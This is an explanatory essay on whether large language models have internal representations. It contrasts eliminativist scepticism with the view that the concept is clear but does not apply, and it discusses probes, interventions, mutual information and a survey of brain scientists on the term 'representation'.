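# Two ways to deny that large language models have representations

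## What does it mean to deny that language models have representations?

A large language model is an artificial neural network that learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Nobody writes down the rules by which these models work, so researchers in a field called interpretability study what happens inside them. They often say that a model's internal states represent things such as parts of speech, the positions of pieces on a game board, the truth of a statement, or the Golden Gate Bridge.

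A sceptic can reject the claim that language models have representations in two ways. One is to hold that the word "representation" is too unclear to use in any theory, including a theory of language models. The other is to accept that the word is clear enough but hold that nothing inside a language model fits it. Both positions are easier to understand once we know what researchers measure and what further claim they make when they call something a representation.

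### From text to a prediction

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called its embedding. These lists pass through a stack of layers. The central operation in each layer is attention, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as a weighted mixing: for every token, the network combines information from the other tokens, gives more weight to those that matter in the context, and updates the token's list with the result. The word "it", for example, starts with the same numbers wherever it occurs, but after a few layers its numbers depend on what "it" refers to in the sentence. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a longer text, the system adds a likely token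 to the end of the input and repeats the process.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Its weights are the numbers that fix how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time over a vast number of examples until the network predicts well. Chatbots are then trained further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, which adjusts the weights again. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations are computed anew for every input. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory warns against conflating the two, because what a network might store in its weights differs from what an activation pattern might carry through the network. Most of the dispute about representation concerns activations.

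Given the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a much higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The input affects the prediction only through the activations, so they must somehow carry the difference between "keys" and "key" through the network. It is natural to say that the model represents the subject as plural. Sceptics dispute whether saying so adds anything true, or anything at all, to the description just given.

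### Probes and interventions

A model's activations are thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether a sentence's subject is plural. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some feature of the text from the activations. To build one for grammatical number, they collect sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, run each sentence through the model, and record the activations at one chosen layer. They then train the probe to predict "singular" or "plural" from these activations alone, adjusting it until its error rate stops falling. If the probe is also accurate on sentences it was not trained on, the activations at that layer carry information about grammatical number.

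Probes are usually much simpler than the models they read. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) explains why by comparing probing to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, surely I can too, but if an adult can follow them, I may still fail, because that adult may be cleverer than I am. Similarly, a powerful probe might work out whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural by a computation that the model could never perform, while a very simple probe is less likely to do so.

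Even a simple probe establishes only a correlation. Information about grammatical number could be present in a model's activations without affecting its output. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. If they remove only the information about number and the model begins to produce verbs that do not agree with their subjects, then the model was relying on that information. Lasri and colleagues (2022), cited by Millière and Buckner, did this and found that the erasure directly impaired subject–verb agreement.

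### How much information a probe finds

"Carries information" has an exact sense here. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the average surprise at learning its value, and the usual unit is the bit, which is the surprise of one toss of a fair coin. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows the value of Y. Mutual information is the difference between them:

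I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

If Y has no bearing on X, knowing Y removes no surprise and the mutual information is zero.

Let X be the number of the subject and Y the probe's verdict. Suppose that half of the test sentences have plural subjects, that the probe is right 90% of the time, and that it errs equally often in each direction. Before anyone consults the probe, X is a fair coin, so H(X) = 1 bit. Afterwards, whichever verdict the probe has given, there is a 90% chance that it is correct and a 10% chance that it is not:

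H(X|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

I(X,Y) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

A probe with 90% accuracy recovers only 0.53 bits, little more than half of the information about the feature. The activations contain at least that much, and may contain more that a better probe might extract.

Mutual information is useful, but it falls well short of representation. It ignores error. A probe that always gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would score a full bit, because anyone could reverse its answers. Mutual information is also symmetric. A map of Toronto carries as much information about the city's streets as the streets carry about the map, yet nobody thinks that the streets represent the map.

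### Vehicle and content

The whole debate needs a distinction between vehicle and content, which is easiest to see in Yetman's running example, a map. The vehicle of a paper map is the sheet and its ink marks, the physical thing that does the representing. The content is the layout of the streets, which is what the map is about and what it can get right or wrong. Somebody can fold the vehicle or spill coffee on it, but can't do either to the content. A map that leaves out a new road is faulty only in its content.

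A street map carries information about many things it does not represent. For example, an expert could tell from the ink on it what kind of ink the printer had in stock. Yetman explains that the map is not about ink because nothing a traveller does with it has to do with ink, whereas the traveller's turns depend on the lines that stand for streets. Having some use for the map is not enough either, since a person who could only soak up spilled milk with it would not be using it as a map. Most serious accounts hold, roughly, that a representation is an internal state that stands in for something, and that the system uses it because it stands in for that thing.

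In a language model, the candidate vehicles are patterns of activation, and the candidate contents are whatever those patterns are supposed to be about, such as the subject's being plural. Interpretability researchers often blur the two because they use the word "feature" for both. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a "feature" is sometimes a component of the network, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. This ambiguity makes it easy to mistake a finding about vehicles for one about content. A researcher who has located a "Golden Gate Bridge feature" has found a direction in activation space that responds to text about the bridge. A sceptic can accept this finding but will want to resist the further claim that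 the direction is *about* the bridge.

### A loose use of the word and a substantial one

Much machine-learning writing does not clearly make the further claim, because it uses "representation" for almost any state between a network's input and its output. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) quotes a well-known definition of deep learning by LeCun and colleagues, in which a network's modules transform the representation at one level into a representation at the next, "starting with the raw input". On that wording, even the unprocessed pixels of a photograph count as a representation.

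The standard complaint against such looseness comes from the philosophy of cognitive science. In *Must cognition be representational?*, Ramsey (2015) criticises connectionism, the tradition of modelling the mind with neural networks, for calling a network's inner nodes and connection weights representations. These parts pass activation along, and Ramsey sees no good reason to call that representing. If anything that the input activates and that then plays a part in the processing counts as a representation, the representational theory of mind becomes the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which Ramsey calls "an utterly vacuous outlook". Ramsey means "vacuous" strictly. Explaining a network's behaviour by its representations, in this sense, only means that some intermediate causes produce the output, and no experiment on a network with inner layers could have shown otherwise.

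Ramsey objects to *defining* cognition by representation, not to representation in general. He argues that when a discipline admits only representational theories, theorists will stretch the word "representation" until their own theories qualify. Ramsey was not writing about language models, but Yetman applies his complaint to machine learning. Ramsey's explanation of why the word gets stretched may not hold there, since an engineer does not need to posit representations to count as an engineer. However, the objection that the word has become empty does not depend on how that happened.

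Landau and Keren do not think the loose use is a mistake, because engineers need a word for the internal encodings they compare, compress and reuse, and "representation" serves them well. They see a problem only when someone uses a result about encodings as a premise for a claim about what models grasp of reality. Williams and colleagues are less sure that the loose use is harmless. They say people presumably chose the word because they assumed that these states really do encode information for the network to use. That seems to describe the literature accurately, since few interpretability researchers who say that a model represents truth mean only that it has activations.

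Cognitive scientists expect more of the word "representation" because they use it to explain behavior. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A purely physical explanation in terms of muscles and neurons would differ for each approach, but if the squirrel has an internal stand-in for the feeder's location, a single explanation covers them all. To explain behavior in this way, a state must at least carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. Many philosophers add that the state must be able to misrepresent, which means being wrong about its object and not merely failing to occur. Yetman leaves this condition out, and how strict the definition is matters a good deal to anyone who wants to deny that language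 models meet it.

A sceptic has something worth denying only if "representation" is used in the substantial sense. Denying that language models have representations in the loose sense would mean claiming that nothing happens in a model between the input text and the prediction. That is false of every language model, as anyone with access to the activations can check, so it is no discovery that they have representations in the loose sense. In what follows, a realist about representation is someone who claims that language models have representations in the substantial sense. Yetman is a realist about at least some of what models do. The 2024 paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* goes further and defends the view that language models satisfy five conditions from philosophical theories of mental representation. Two of these conditions are that the states carry information about the world and that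 they arise from a process of selection, which training is supposed to provide.

### The two positions

Eliminativism is the view that theories should drop the concept of representation because it is unclear. It draws mostly on the study of brains. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers and found them unsure when to say that a brain state represents something, though fairly willing to say that it responds to a stimulus or carries information about it. In a later summary, *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences”*, they call the concept unclear and confused. They consider elimination as one of three remedies there, but doubt that it would succeed. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept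 of Representation*, want to keep the term and treat its ambiguity as a sign of science in progress. None of these papers is about language models, so eliminativism about language models is a reconstruction that applies the complaint about brain science to a field that uses the word at least as freely. It needs premises of its own, above all that the concept is too unclear to be worth repairing.

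The other position is that "representation" has a clear meaning and language models do not meet it. To defend it, someone must name a condition that every representation meets and show that no state of a language model meets it. Pure examples are rare here too. The nearest in name is *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), which calls language models "anti-representationalist" because they derive meanings from the contexts of words within language and presuppose nothing outside it. Even if that is correct, it seems to affect only some of what a model might represent. Whether a grammatical subject is singular or plural is a fact within language, and a model could represent it without any contact with the things the words refer to. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) separates the question of whether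 models rely on representations from the question of what any such representations represent. A more recent conference paper, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, is sceptical only about the second. It grants that activations represent statistics about which words occur together and, after fine-tuning, human beliefs, but denies that they represent the world.

Both positions accept the data. Sceptics of either kind can agree that the activations exist, that they cause the model's outputs, and that they correlate with features of the text and, through the text, with things people write about. If a probe recovers 0.53 bits of information about grammatical number, both can accept that result too, because the definition of mutual information does not involve the concept of representation.

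They would describe the same experiment differently. Suppose a model is given a sentence with a singular subject and produces a plural verb. Researchers apply their probe to the activations, and it classifies them as "plural". They then shift the activations towards values that the probe classifies as "singular", changing nothing else, and the model produces the correct verb. Millière and Buckner describe this procedure and would count such a result as defeasible evidence of misrepresentation, provided some theory of content has already supplied a standard of correctness. A realist who has such a theory will say that the model wrongly represented the subject as plural.

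Someone who denies applicability accepts every step of the experiment but says that the realist's conclusion is false. On this view, the state helped cause the wrong verb, but it was not mistaken about the subject, because it did not meet the condition for being about anything. The eliminativist also accepts every step but sides with neither of them. The eliminativist thinks that nobody has said clearly enough what further fact is in dispute, beyond the probe's reading, the shift and the change of verb, for "it misrepresented the subject" to be either true or false.

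An eliminativist who answers "no" when asked whether language models have representations has misspoken, because "no" implies that the question makes sense, and the eliminativist thinks it does not, or not yet. It is therefore far from obvious that one person can hold both views at once. The two sceptics would also change their minds for different reasons. A new experiment could persuade the person who denies applicability if it found a state that met the condition they had named. Before such an experiment could persuade the eliminativist, they would need a definition of representation that settles which results count for it and which count against it.

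## Is the concept of representation too unclear to keep?

Many good scientific words are unclear. Biologists use "gene" in several ways that don't quite fit together, and genetics has managed well enough. So an eliminativist has to show more than that researchers use "representation" loosely. Spelled out, the argument for dropping the concept has four premises:

1. The concept of representation is unclear.
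2. Its unclarity does harm.
3. A better definition would not repair it.
4. Something else can do its work.

The argument needs all of these premises. If the unclarity does no harm, there is no reason to act on it. If a definition would remove the unclarity, researchers should adopt the definition. If nothing else can replace the concept, dropping it might do more harm than the confusion does.

The premises also need different kinds of evidence. To show that the concept is unclear, one has to show that people who use the word cannot tell when it applies, or what follows when it does. Listing the different things people mean by it isn't enough, since "bank" has two meanings and both are clear. To show harm, one needs cases where researchers reached a wrong conclusion or argued pointlessly because of the word, and some reason to think that these outweigh whatever good the looseness does. The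 claim that no definition would help needs a record of failed attempts or, better, an argument that any attempt must fail. To judge a replacement, one first has to know what people use the concept for.

Systematic evidence on how researchers use the word is scarce, and much of what there is comes from a single survey.

### The survey

Favela and Machery investigated what researchers mean by "representation" using an elicitation study, a method from linguistics. The experimenter asks people to apply a word to a case and infers from their answers what they mean by it, rather than asking them to define it. Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. They received 736 completed surveys. After excluding some respondents, such as those who could not say what the survey had been about, they analysed the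 answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Nearly nine in ten of the scientists were in the United States.

Each respondent read four short stories about a brain experiment. In a typical one, volunteers look at alternating pictures of faces and houses while a scientist records activity in the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Respondents saw a graph of the activity and then rated six descriptions of it on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Three were intentional in the philosophical sense, meaning that they describe one thing as standing for another: the activity *represents* the faces, *is about* them, or *identifies* them. Two were merely causal: the activity *responds to* the faces or *processes* them. The last was that the activity *carries information* about them.

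The stories varied in ways that ought to matter to anyone with a definite idea of what a representation is.

| Study | What the stories described | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A single neuron, or a whole brain area | No detectable difference |
| Specificity | An area that responds only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more when the area responded only to faces; neuroscientists showed no significant difference |
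| Function | A bare correlation with faces, or an area that also belongs to a wider face-recognition network | No detectable difference |
| Misrepresentation | An area for faces that responds, once, to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

Apart from specificity, these differences hardly affected the answers, but the choice of wording did. In the study of scale, the choice among the six descriptions accounted for about a fifth of the variance in the ratings, and the choice between a neuron and an area accounted for no more than a thousandth. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted that the activity responded to faces, processed them and carried information about them. Their average answer for "represents" was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and the averages for "is about" and "identifies" were similar. The answers clustered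 around the middle of the scale, so these averages did not result from two confident groups disagreeing with each other.

Towards the end of the survey, respondents could answer only yes or no to a blunter question, "Does cognition involve representations?" An overwhelming majority in all three disciplines answered yes.

Favela and Machery call this shared commitment "mainstream representationalism". In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Baker found it odd to name the wide use of a word as if it were a doctrine when nobody knows what the people using it are committed to. Favela and Machery answered in *Reply to Ben Baker* that they had set out to show exactly this. In their view, researchers think representations are important for understanding the mind but do not really know what "representation" means.

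### What a middling answer means

Favela and Machery call the concept of representation both unclear and confused. Machery explained the difference in a podcast episode, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks 2025). A concept is unclear when its users have few commitments about what follows from applying it. It is confused when they use one word for two different things, in this case representations and natural signs. Smoke is a natural sign of fire, and unlike a map, it is not mistaken when there is no fire. Neuroscientists and psychologists would not say that the face area misrepresents a house, so Favela and Machery infer that the difference between representations and natural signs plays little part in how these scientists use the word "representation".

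However, someone who ticks the middle box may be unsure about the case rather than the concept. If doctors were given two lines about a patient with a headache and asked whether they agree that it is a migraine, most would probably neither agree nor disagree, even though they know what a migraine is and would agree that some people get them. The stories in the survey also give little detail. They describe what a brain area responds to, but mostly leave out what the rest of the brain does with the response. If whether a state is a representation depends on how the system uses it, respondents need that missing detail to decide, and even someone with a clear concept of representation should tick the middle box.

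The study of function partly answers this. Half its respondents learned that the area belonged to a wider network, and it made no difference to their ratings for "represents". If they had been waiting to hear how the area's activity was used, this should have helped, though perhaps not enough. They learned that the area passes its activity on to a face-recognition network, but not that the network uses this activity as a stand-in for faces, which is the distinction Ramsey pressed against connectionism. The philosophers gave middling answers too. They were the most likely in the sample to have explicit conditions for representation in mind, so their hesitation looks more like the doctors' than like that of people who are unsure what a word means.

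The respondents' preference for the causal wording is also unsurprising, because "responds to" claims less than "represents" and anyone can see from the graph that it is true. Their preference doesn't show that "represents" is unclear. Similarly, a witness will more readily swear that a car drove away than that the driver fled, even if the meaning of "flee" is clear.

The reluctance to speak of misrepresentation has a similar explanation. A reader of Favela and Machery's summary suggested that scientists might want to know much more about what a brain area is doing before they say it has made an error. One of the two replied that their data could not rule this out, and that the only point against it was that the face area is so well known for processing faces that a response to a house should look like an error. The results give the reader's suggestion some support. The choice among the six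 descriptions accounted for only about 2% of the variance in this study, compared with roughly 20% in the other three, so respondents seem to have been reluctant to attribute error to the brain under almost any description.

Rosa Cao, a philosopher who trained as a neuroscientist, thinks that researchers can use "representation" confidently in various ways that the survey missed. On the podcast she speculated that systems neuroscientists often use the word for the shape of the current neural activity, while people who come from computer science use it for anything that carries information about the stimulus. The sample was too small to compare subfields. Still, if it had contained sizeable groups with definite but opposed views of these cases, their answers should have clustered at the ends of the scale, and they didn't.

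The remaining evidence moderately supports the claim that many brain scientists use "representation" without settled conditions for applying it. Respondents treated a neuron and a whole brain area alike, but this is weaker evidence because a definite concept might apply to both, as "map" applies to both an atlas page and a globe. Their indifference to function is harder to reconcile with a definite concept, because most careful accounts treat use as essential to representation. But these findings are about how people use a concept, and they leave open whether a clear one is available.

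### The people who were not asked

None of this is yet evidence about machine learning. The survey was about brains, and the research assistants who compiled its mailing list at first collected computer scientists' addresses too but then set them aside. When Inman Harvey, a long-standing critic of talk about representation, commented on Favela and Machery's summary that AI researchers were missing, he was told that this was "definitely one of the limitations of the project" and that getting scientists to take part at all had been hard. The one earlier survey that Favela and Machery cite, by Vilarroya in 2017, was also about neural representation.

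To extend the result to language models, an eliminativist would need to run the same experiment with a layer of a neural network in place of the fusiform face area and machine-learning researchers in place of neuroscientists. The outcome is hard to predict. Cao told Middlebrooks that in computer science any activation in a deep network counts as a representation, whether or not anything later in the network uses it. If she is right, respondents would strongly agree, with little hesitation, that the layer represents faces, and the concept would be perfectly clear but nearly empty. The eliminativist would then not find the unclarity that Favela and Machery found in brain science and would have to look for confusion instead, for instance by asking whether the same respondents also think the layer can be *wrong* about a face. Respondents who said yes to both questions but couldn't say what makes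 the layer wrong would be using one word for both a bare activation and something much more like a map.

Other evidence is less direct and comes from the testimony of people who know the field. *What are we talking about?* describes the notion of representation as fuzzy in both artificial intelligence and neuroscience. It reports that people use the term for anything from a simple correlation to a model of the world that works offline, and members of the group that wrote it hold opposing views on how to define it. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, which opens a collection of papers on representation in neuroscience and AI, also reports a "marked lack of agreement" about what the term means. This fits what Landau and Keren found in machine-learning texts, where the word covers even raw pixels. But people can disagree about a term while each is clear about what they mean by it,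 so the premise that the concept is unclear has weaker support for language models than for brains.

### Does the looseness do harm?

A survey of this kind cannot show that a concept does harm, because it does not track how the concept affects anyone's research. In *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, Favela and Machery nonetheless argued from the results that the concept "should be reformed or eliminated from use". In the published version, they claim only that the uncertainty might not be harmless if it is widespread, and they stay neutral between reform and elimination.

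Favela and Machery's main example comes from research on embodied cognition. When people retrieve a concept, such as kicking, brain areas for movement and perception sometimes become active. Some researchers think these areas are part of how the brain represents the concept, while critics say the activity is incidental and the representation lies elsewhere. Favela and Machery think the two sides are unlikely to settle this until somebody says more exactly what a representation is.

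The word "representation" may not be to blame. Calling activity in the motor areas "incidental" is a causal claim, because it implies that people would grasp the concept just as well if those areas were inactive. Researchers could test this without a theory of representation by disrupting those areas and checking whether people still understand "kick". Lasri and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a language model when they erased grammatical number from its activations. If such disputes can be pursued in causal terms, the example is better evidence that researchers could do without the concept of representation than that the concept does damage.

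Favela and Machery have another worry that is closer to the study of language models. Brain researchers use methods such as multi-voxel pattern analysis to find out what the brain represents, and where. In this method, a classifier learns to identify the stimulus from a pattern of brain activity, much as a probe reads a feature from activations. If "representation" is imprecise, it is hard to say what these methods reveal. That seems right, but a researcher can avoid the difficulty by reporting only what the classifier decoded. Most of the harms discussed on Middlebrooks's podcast arose when someone read more into the result. Cao complained about philosophers who read that there are neural representations and conclude that science has vindicated their talk of mental ones. John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, thought that his colleagues mislead themselves in the same way. Researchers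 on the stretch reflex, he observed, seldom say that the sense organ in a muscle *represents* the muscle's position. When they find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, they do say "represents", because the task is a cognitive one and ordinary talk about the mind influences them.

If the problem is that people slide between two meanings of "representation", the solution is to keep those meanings apart. Cao would let each subfield keep using the word as long as people say which sense they mean. Krakauer doubts that they will, and mentions students who have come to him confused by the word. They disagree about whether scientists will be careful enough, and neither view implies that both meanings should be dropped.

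Favela objected to calling AI systems "creative" or saying that they "hallucinate", because the public and the funding agencies take such words at face value. In his view, the systems are not thinking but only finding patterns between inputs and outputs. Although Favela leans towards eliminativism about the brain, his objection here is that these concepts do not apply to AI, not that they are unclear. To say that a chatbot does not really hallucinate, one must have a fair idea of what hallucinating is.

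Machery's own example is the best candidate for harm caused by unclarity itself. He argued that even when neuroscientists mean very little by "representation", the word primes them to look for one sort of explanation and overlook others, such as models that treat the brain as a dynamical system. This would be harmful if the neglected models were better. But a concept might equally well direct attention toward better explanations, and this possibility leads to the most important objection to the survey.

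### What else a concept can do

In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) accepts that it shows that scientists are unsure which brain activity to call representational. He denies that this bears on whether the concept is useful, unless its only use is to sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Researchers who study misinformation have borrowed the concept of a virus, along with epidemiologists' mathematical models, but none of them thinks that a false rumour is a virus. Engineers likewise model traffic with fluid mechanics. If they were surveyed on whether a traffic jam "is a fluid", their answers would be inconsistent, and we couldn't judge from them how much fluid mechanics helps engineers.

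Richmond (2026) later extends the criticism, in *Experimental philosophy of science*, to most philosophical work on scientific concepts, which asks what falls under a concept and why. Concepts can also suggest questions, make a method applicable, or help separate laboratories recognise that they have found the same pattern. One of his examples is John Craig, who in 1699 based a theory of probability on Newton's physics, treating probabilities as "velocities of suspicion". Nobody would defend this as a classification, but it gave Craig a formal framework he had lacked.

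Richmond also describes how to test whether a concept is useful. Experimenters give people a task, vary the concept they bring to it, and measure what changes. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo did this in 2010 with the concept of function. She described a simple system to some people by its mechanism and to others by what its parts were for, then asked them what caused what. People given the mechanical description seemed to look for a cause that transmits something to its effect, whereas those given the functional description seemed to ask what would have happened without the cause. Experimenters could similarly tell one group of interpretability researchers that a certain direction in a model's activations represents plural subjects, tell another only that it correlates with plural subjects and affects the verb, and see which group better predicts how the model will handle unfamiliar sentences.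 The result would bear on whether the concept is harmful or replaceable far more directly than any survey of opinions.

Richmond somewhat overstates his opponents' view. He says they conclude that the concept must be abandoned or changed because it plays no useful role, which is closer to the 2022 preprint than to what they published. But he is still right on his main point, that unclarity about when a word applies is not by itself a reason to give it up. He adds that he has not defended the concept of representation, only shown that this kind of evidence cannot justify rejecting it.

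A realist about language models should hesitate before accepting his help. In the virus and fluid cases, the borrowed word is useful but not literally true of its new object. If "represents" works the same way, saying that an activation pattern represents the subject as plural is, like saying that traffic flows, a convenient way to apply tools first developed for other things, in this case maps and sentences. That would justify keeping the word, against the eliminativist, but it would mean giving up the claim that a language model's states really are representations.

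### Would a better definition help?

To reform a concept is to keep the word and tighten its meaning. Favela and Machery think that reforming "representation" would mean specifying how a system has to use a state and how the state has to depend on what it represents, and separating representations from natural signs. Philosophers have proposed several such definitions. Favela and Machery doubt that brain scientists would adopt any of them, since philosophical work on representation has had little influence on laboratory research and scientists show little interest in clarifying the concept.

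Machery told Middlebrooks that he used to favour such projects, partly because they gave philosophers a job to do. Since then he has looked at several historical cases and found that scientists either ignored the improved definition or soon distorted it. Cao offered temperature as a counterexample, because the people who worked with the concept made it precise from the bottom up. Machery agreed that it was a great example and noted that, according to the historian Hasok Chang, the process took hundreds of years.

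The same conversation included a typical attempt to reform the concept. Krakauer proposed that a representation exists only while someone is consciously and overtly using it, which excludes a memory nobody is recalling and a document inside a closed laptop. Machery replied that a map of Paris buried in his garden would still be a map of Paris, and accused Krakauer of merely stipulating a definition. Cao thought that a memory counts as long as the system stores it in a standard format and can reliably retrieve it. Their views were clear but incompatible, and they had no agreed way to choose between them.

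All this suggests that nobody will persuade brain scientists to adopt a better definition, but it doesn't show that a better definition is impossible. Neuroscientists need a vocabulary that works for thousands of laboratories, but someone who asks whether language models have representations can state a definition, as Yetman does, and check the models against it without the profession's consent. Showing that this must also fail would take a stronger argument.

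One commenter on Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's essay argues that the trouble with "neural representation" is a category error, not imprecision. The phrase brings meaning into a domain of causes, and no number of correlations between firing rates and stimuli can settle what something means. If that is so, no definition in causal terms can succeed. But the argument assumes that causal facts, including facts about use and history, cannot fix what a state is about, and most theories of content say that they can. It also fits poorly with eliminativism, because it supports the view that the concept is clear but does not apply. Someone who understands meaning well enough to see that it does not belong among firing neurons also understands it well enough to say that neurons have none.

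Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue that a definition would be premature. In their view, a scientific concept is partly defined by its goal, the kind of knowledge researchers hope to gain with it. The goal of "neural representation" is to explain how nervous systems perceive, remember and so on. Nobody yet knows what a successful explanation will look like. It might depend on single neurons or on the dynamics of whole networks, and the capacities to be explained are only roughly defined. The word will stay ambiguous until the science settles this, and philosophers cannot make it more precise than the evidence allows.

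Their best illustration is the retina. If you press on your closed eye, you see patches of light, because retinal neurons respond to pressure as well as to light. Yet scientists say that these neurons represent light and not pressure, since only the response to light helps to explain vision. The causal facts alone don't determine which of the two the neurons represent. That also depends on what the researchers want to explain, and if that is still vague, the attribution will be vague too.

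Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa grant the eliminativist that the concept is unclear and that a definition would not help at present. But they conclude that scientists should put up with the unclarity, since research could not otherwise go on. They do object to people who use the word for professional advantage or for no explanatory purpose. The commenter on their essay fairly asks how anyone will recognise success if the goal is itself unspecified.

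For language models, the case for patience is mixed. Researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat any experiment exactly, and some of the abilities they study have sharp boundaries, such as making a verb agree with its subject. When the ability to be explained is that definite, not knowing enough is a poor reason to tolerate an ambiguous word. But interpretability researchers have not settled whether the vehicles of representation are neurons, directions in activation space or something else, and "understanding" a story is at least as vague a target for explanation as anything in neuroscience. An eliminativist who wants to drop the concept entirely would have to show that waiting is pointless in these harder cases too.

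### Dropping the word, or living with it

Scientists have eliminated concepts before. When Middlebrooks asked for examples, his guests named the ether and phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Chemists dropped phlogiston because they found that it did not exist, not because they were unsure what the word meant, so the precedent favours someone who denies that anything in a language model is a representation. Favela and Machery recognise another ground for elimination, that a concept makes for misleading or problematic discourse, and mention proposals to drop "qualia", "emotion" and "innateness", all of which are still in use. These proposals are closer to what an eliminativist about representation has in mind.

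Favela and Machery doubt elimination for practical reasons, because the word "representation" is used everywhere and any alternative would have to become as widely accepted across neuroscience and psychology. *Reply to Inês Hipólito* adds that most scientists of brain and mind might not find elimination practical or even desirable. Reform and elimination face much the same obstacle, since researchers who ignore philosophers' definitions of the word are unlikely to stop using it because philosophers tell them to.

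The remaining option is to live with the imprecision. Favela and Machery take this idea from the historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, who wrote of an "epistemology of the imprecise", and developed it in a follow-up paper, *The concept of representation in the brain sciences*. The model is again "gene". A molecular biologist and a behavioural biologist can talk to each other because neither insists on an exact meaning, and perhaps "representation" does the same for people who study the mind at different scales. Machery said this was an afterthought in the original survey that became more important in the later exchange, and he called it a gambit more than a full answer. Favela is still less patient with the term, and told Middlebrooks his sense was "let's just get rid of this term altogether".

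In *Where did real representations go*, Krakauer reads the follow-up as arguing that the term probably refers to nothing real, so scientists should tolerate and even encourage its imprecision. He calls this a sad fate for a deep and important concept. He said on the podcast that anyone who spends a week on a neurology ward will see patients who have lost their mental representations and will stop doubting that they exist. He proposes a more limited elimination, in which scientists would keep the word for what people do when they think and plan but stop using it for informational content in neurons.

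The comparison with genes also needs evidence that Favela and Machery have not yet given. Biologists can point to discoveries that came from talking across fields. A similar defense of "representation" would have to show that using the word loosely has led to results and not just to conversation. Harvey's comment on the survey shows how researchers can misunderstand each other. Some use representations to explain other things, while others think representation itself needs explaining, so two people can both answer yes to "Does cognition involve representations?" without noticing how deeply they disagree.

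The survey does give eliminativists some encouragement about replacements, since neuroscientists and psychologists were already comfortable with causal and informational descriptions of the same brain activity. But their comfort with these descriptions doesn't show that the descriptions can do everything that talk of representation does. Frances Egan, a Rutgers philosopher who thinks that talk of representation is always a matter of what is useful to the theorist, explained its use on Middlebrooks's podcast with the example of a frog that catches flies. Many causes lie between the fly and the flick of the tongue. Saying that a state in the frog's brain represents a fly picks out what matters for explaining how the frog gets its food, and it lets the theorist count a snap at a fly as a success and a snap at something else as an error. Similarly, when a language model is about to write "are"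 after "The keys to the cabinet", its activations correlate with many things besides the subject's grammatical number. Somebody who gives up the word "represents" needs another way to say why the subject's number, rather than one of those other things, explains the verb.

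## What could replace talk of representation?

When chemists gave up phlogiston, they already had oxygen, which explained burning better. An eliminativist about representation needs a similar replacement, or at least a reason to think that nothing of value would be lost without the concept. Another way of describing a language model isn't enough, because researchers could describe it as billions of multiplications and learn little from doing so.

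Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, asks whether psychologists should describe thoughts by their contents even if a good theory of the mind's inner processes never mentions content. Defenders of content can reply that they are describing the mind at a different level. Devitt accepts this reply only if talk of content explains something that the other theory doesn't, and if the facts about content plausibly depend on the facts in that theory, as facts about water depend on facts about H₂O. Without these conditions, he thinks, the reply could save any folk opinion from any science. An eliminativist about language models can argue that talk of representation fails the first condition, because it would explain nothing more once somebody had described the activations in another vocabulary.

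### Causes and information

The simplest replacement is to report only what a model's activations correlate with and what they cause. The brain scientists whom Favela and Machery surveyed already preferred such descriptions. Researchers can still report everything that a probe or an intervention measures. They can also still talk about the world, because they can measure the mutual information between activations and any variable they choose, such as whether a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

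Egan's frog example raised the same difficulty. A state correlates with many things, and information alone does not pick out one of them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out on the sceptic's behalf that any model that learns to predict the products of a complex process will develop internal variables that correlate with variables in that process.

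An eliminativist can reply by combining causes with correlations. The correlation that matters is then the one that explains why a state's effects help the model predict the next word. After "The keys to the cabinet", that is the correlation with the subject's number, since a state that tracked only the noun's length would be little help in choosing between "is" and "are". This is a good answer to Egan's question about which correlation matters. But according to Beckmann and Queloz, Yetman uses almost the same condition to define representation, requiring that the state play a causal role in the model's behaviour and that the model exploit it in a way that explains its success. An eliminativist who adopts this condition and drops the word "representation" has therefore reformed the concept and renamed it, rather than eliminated it.

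### Form without content

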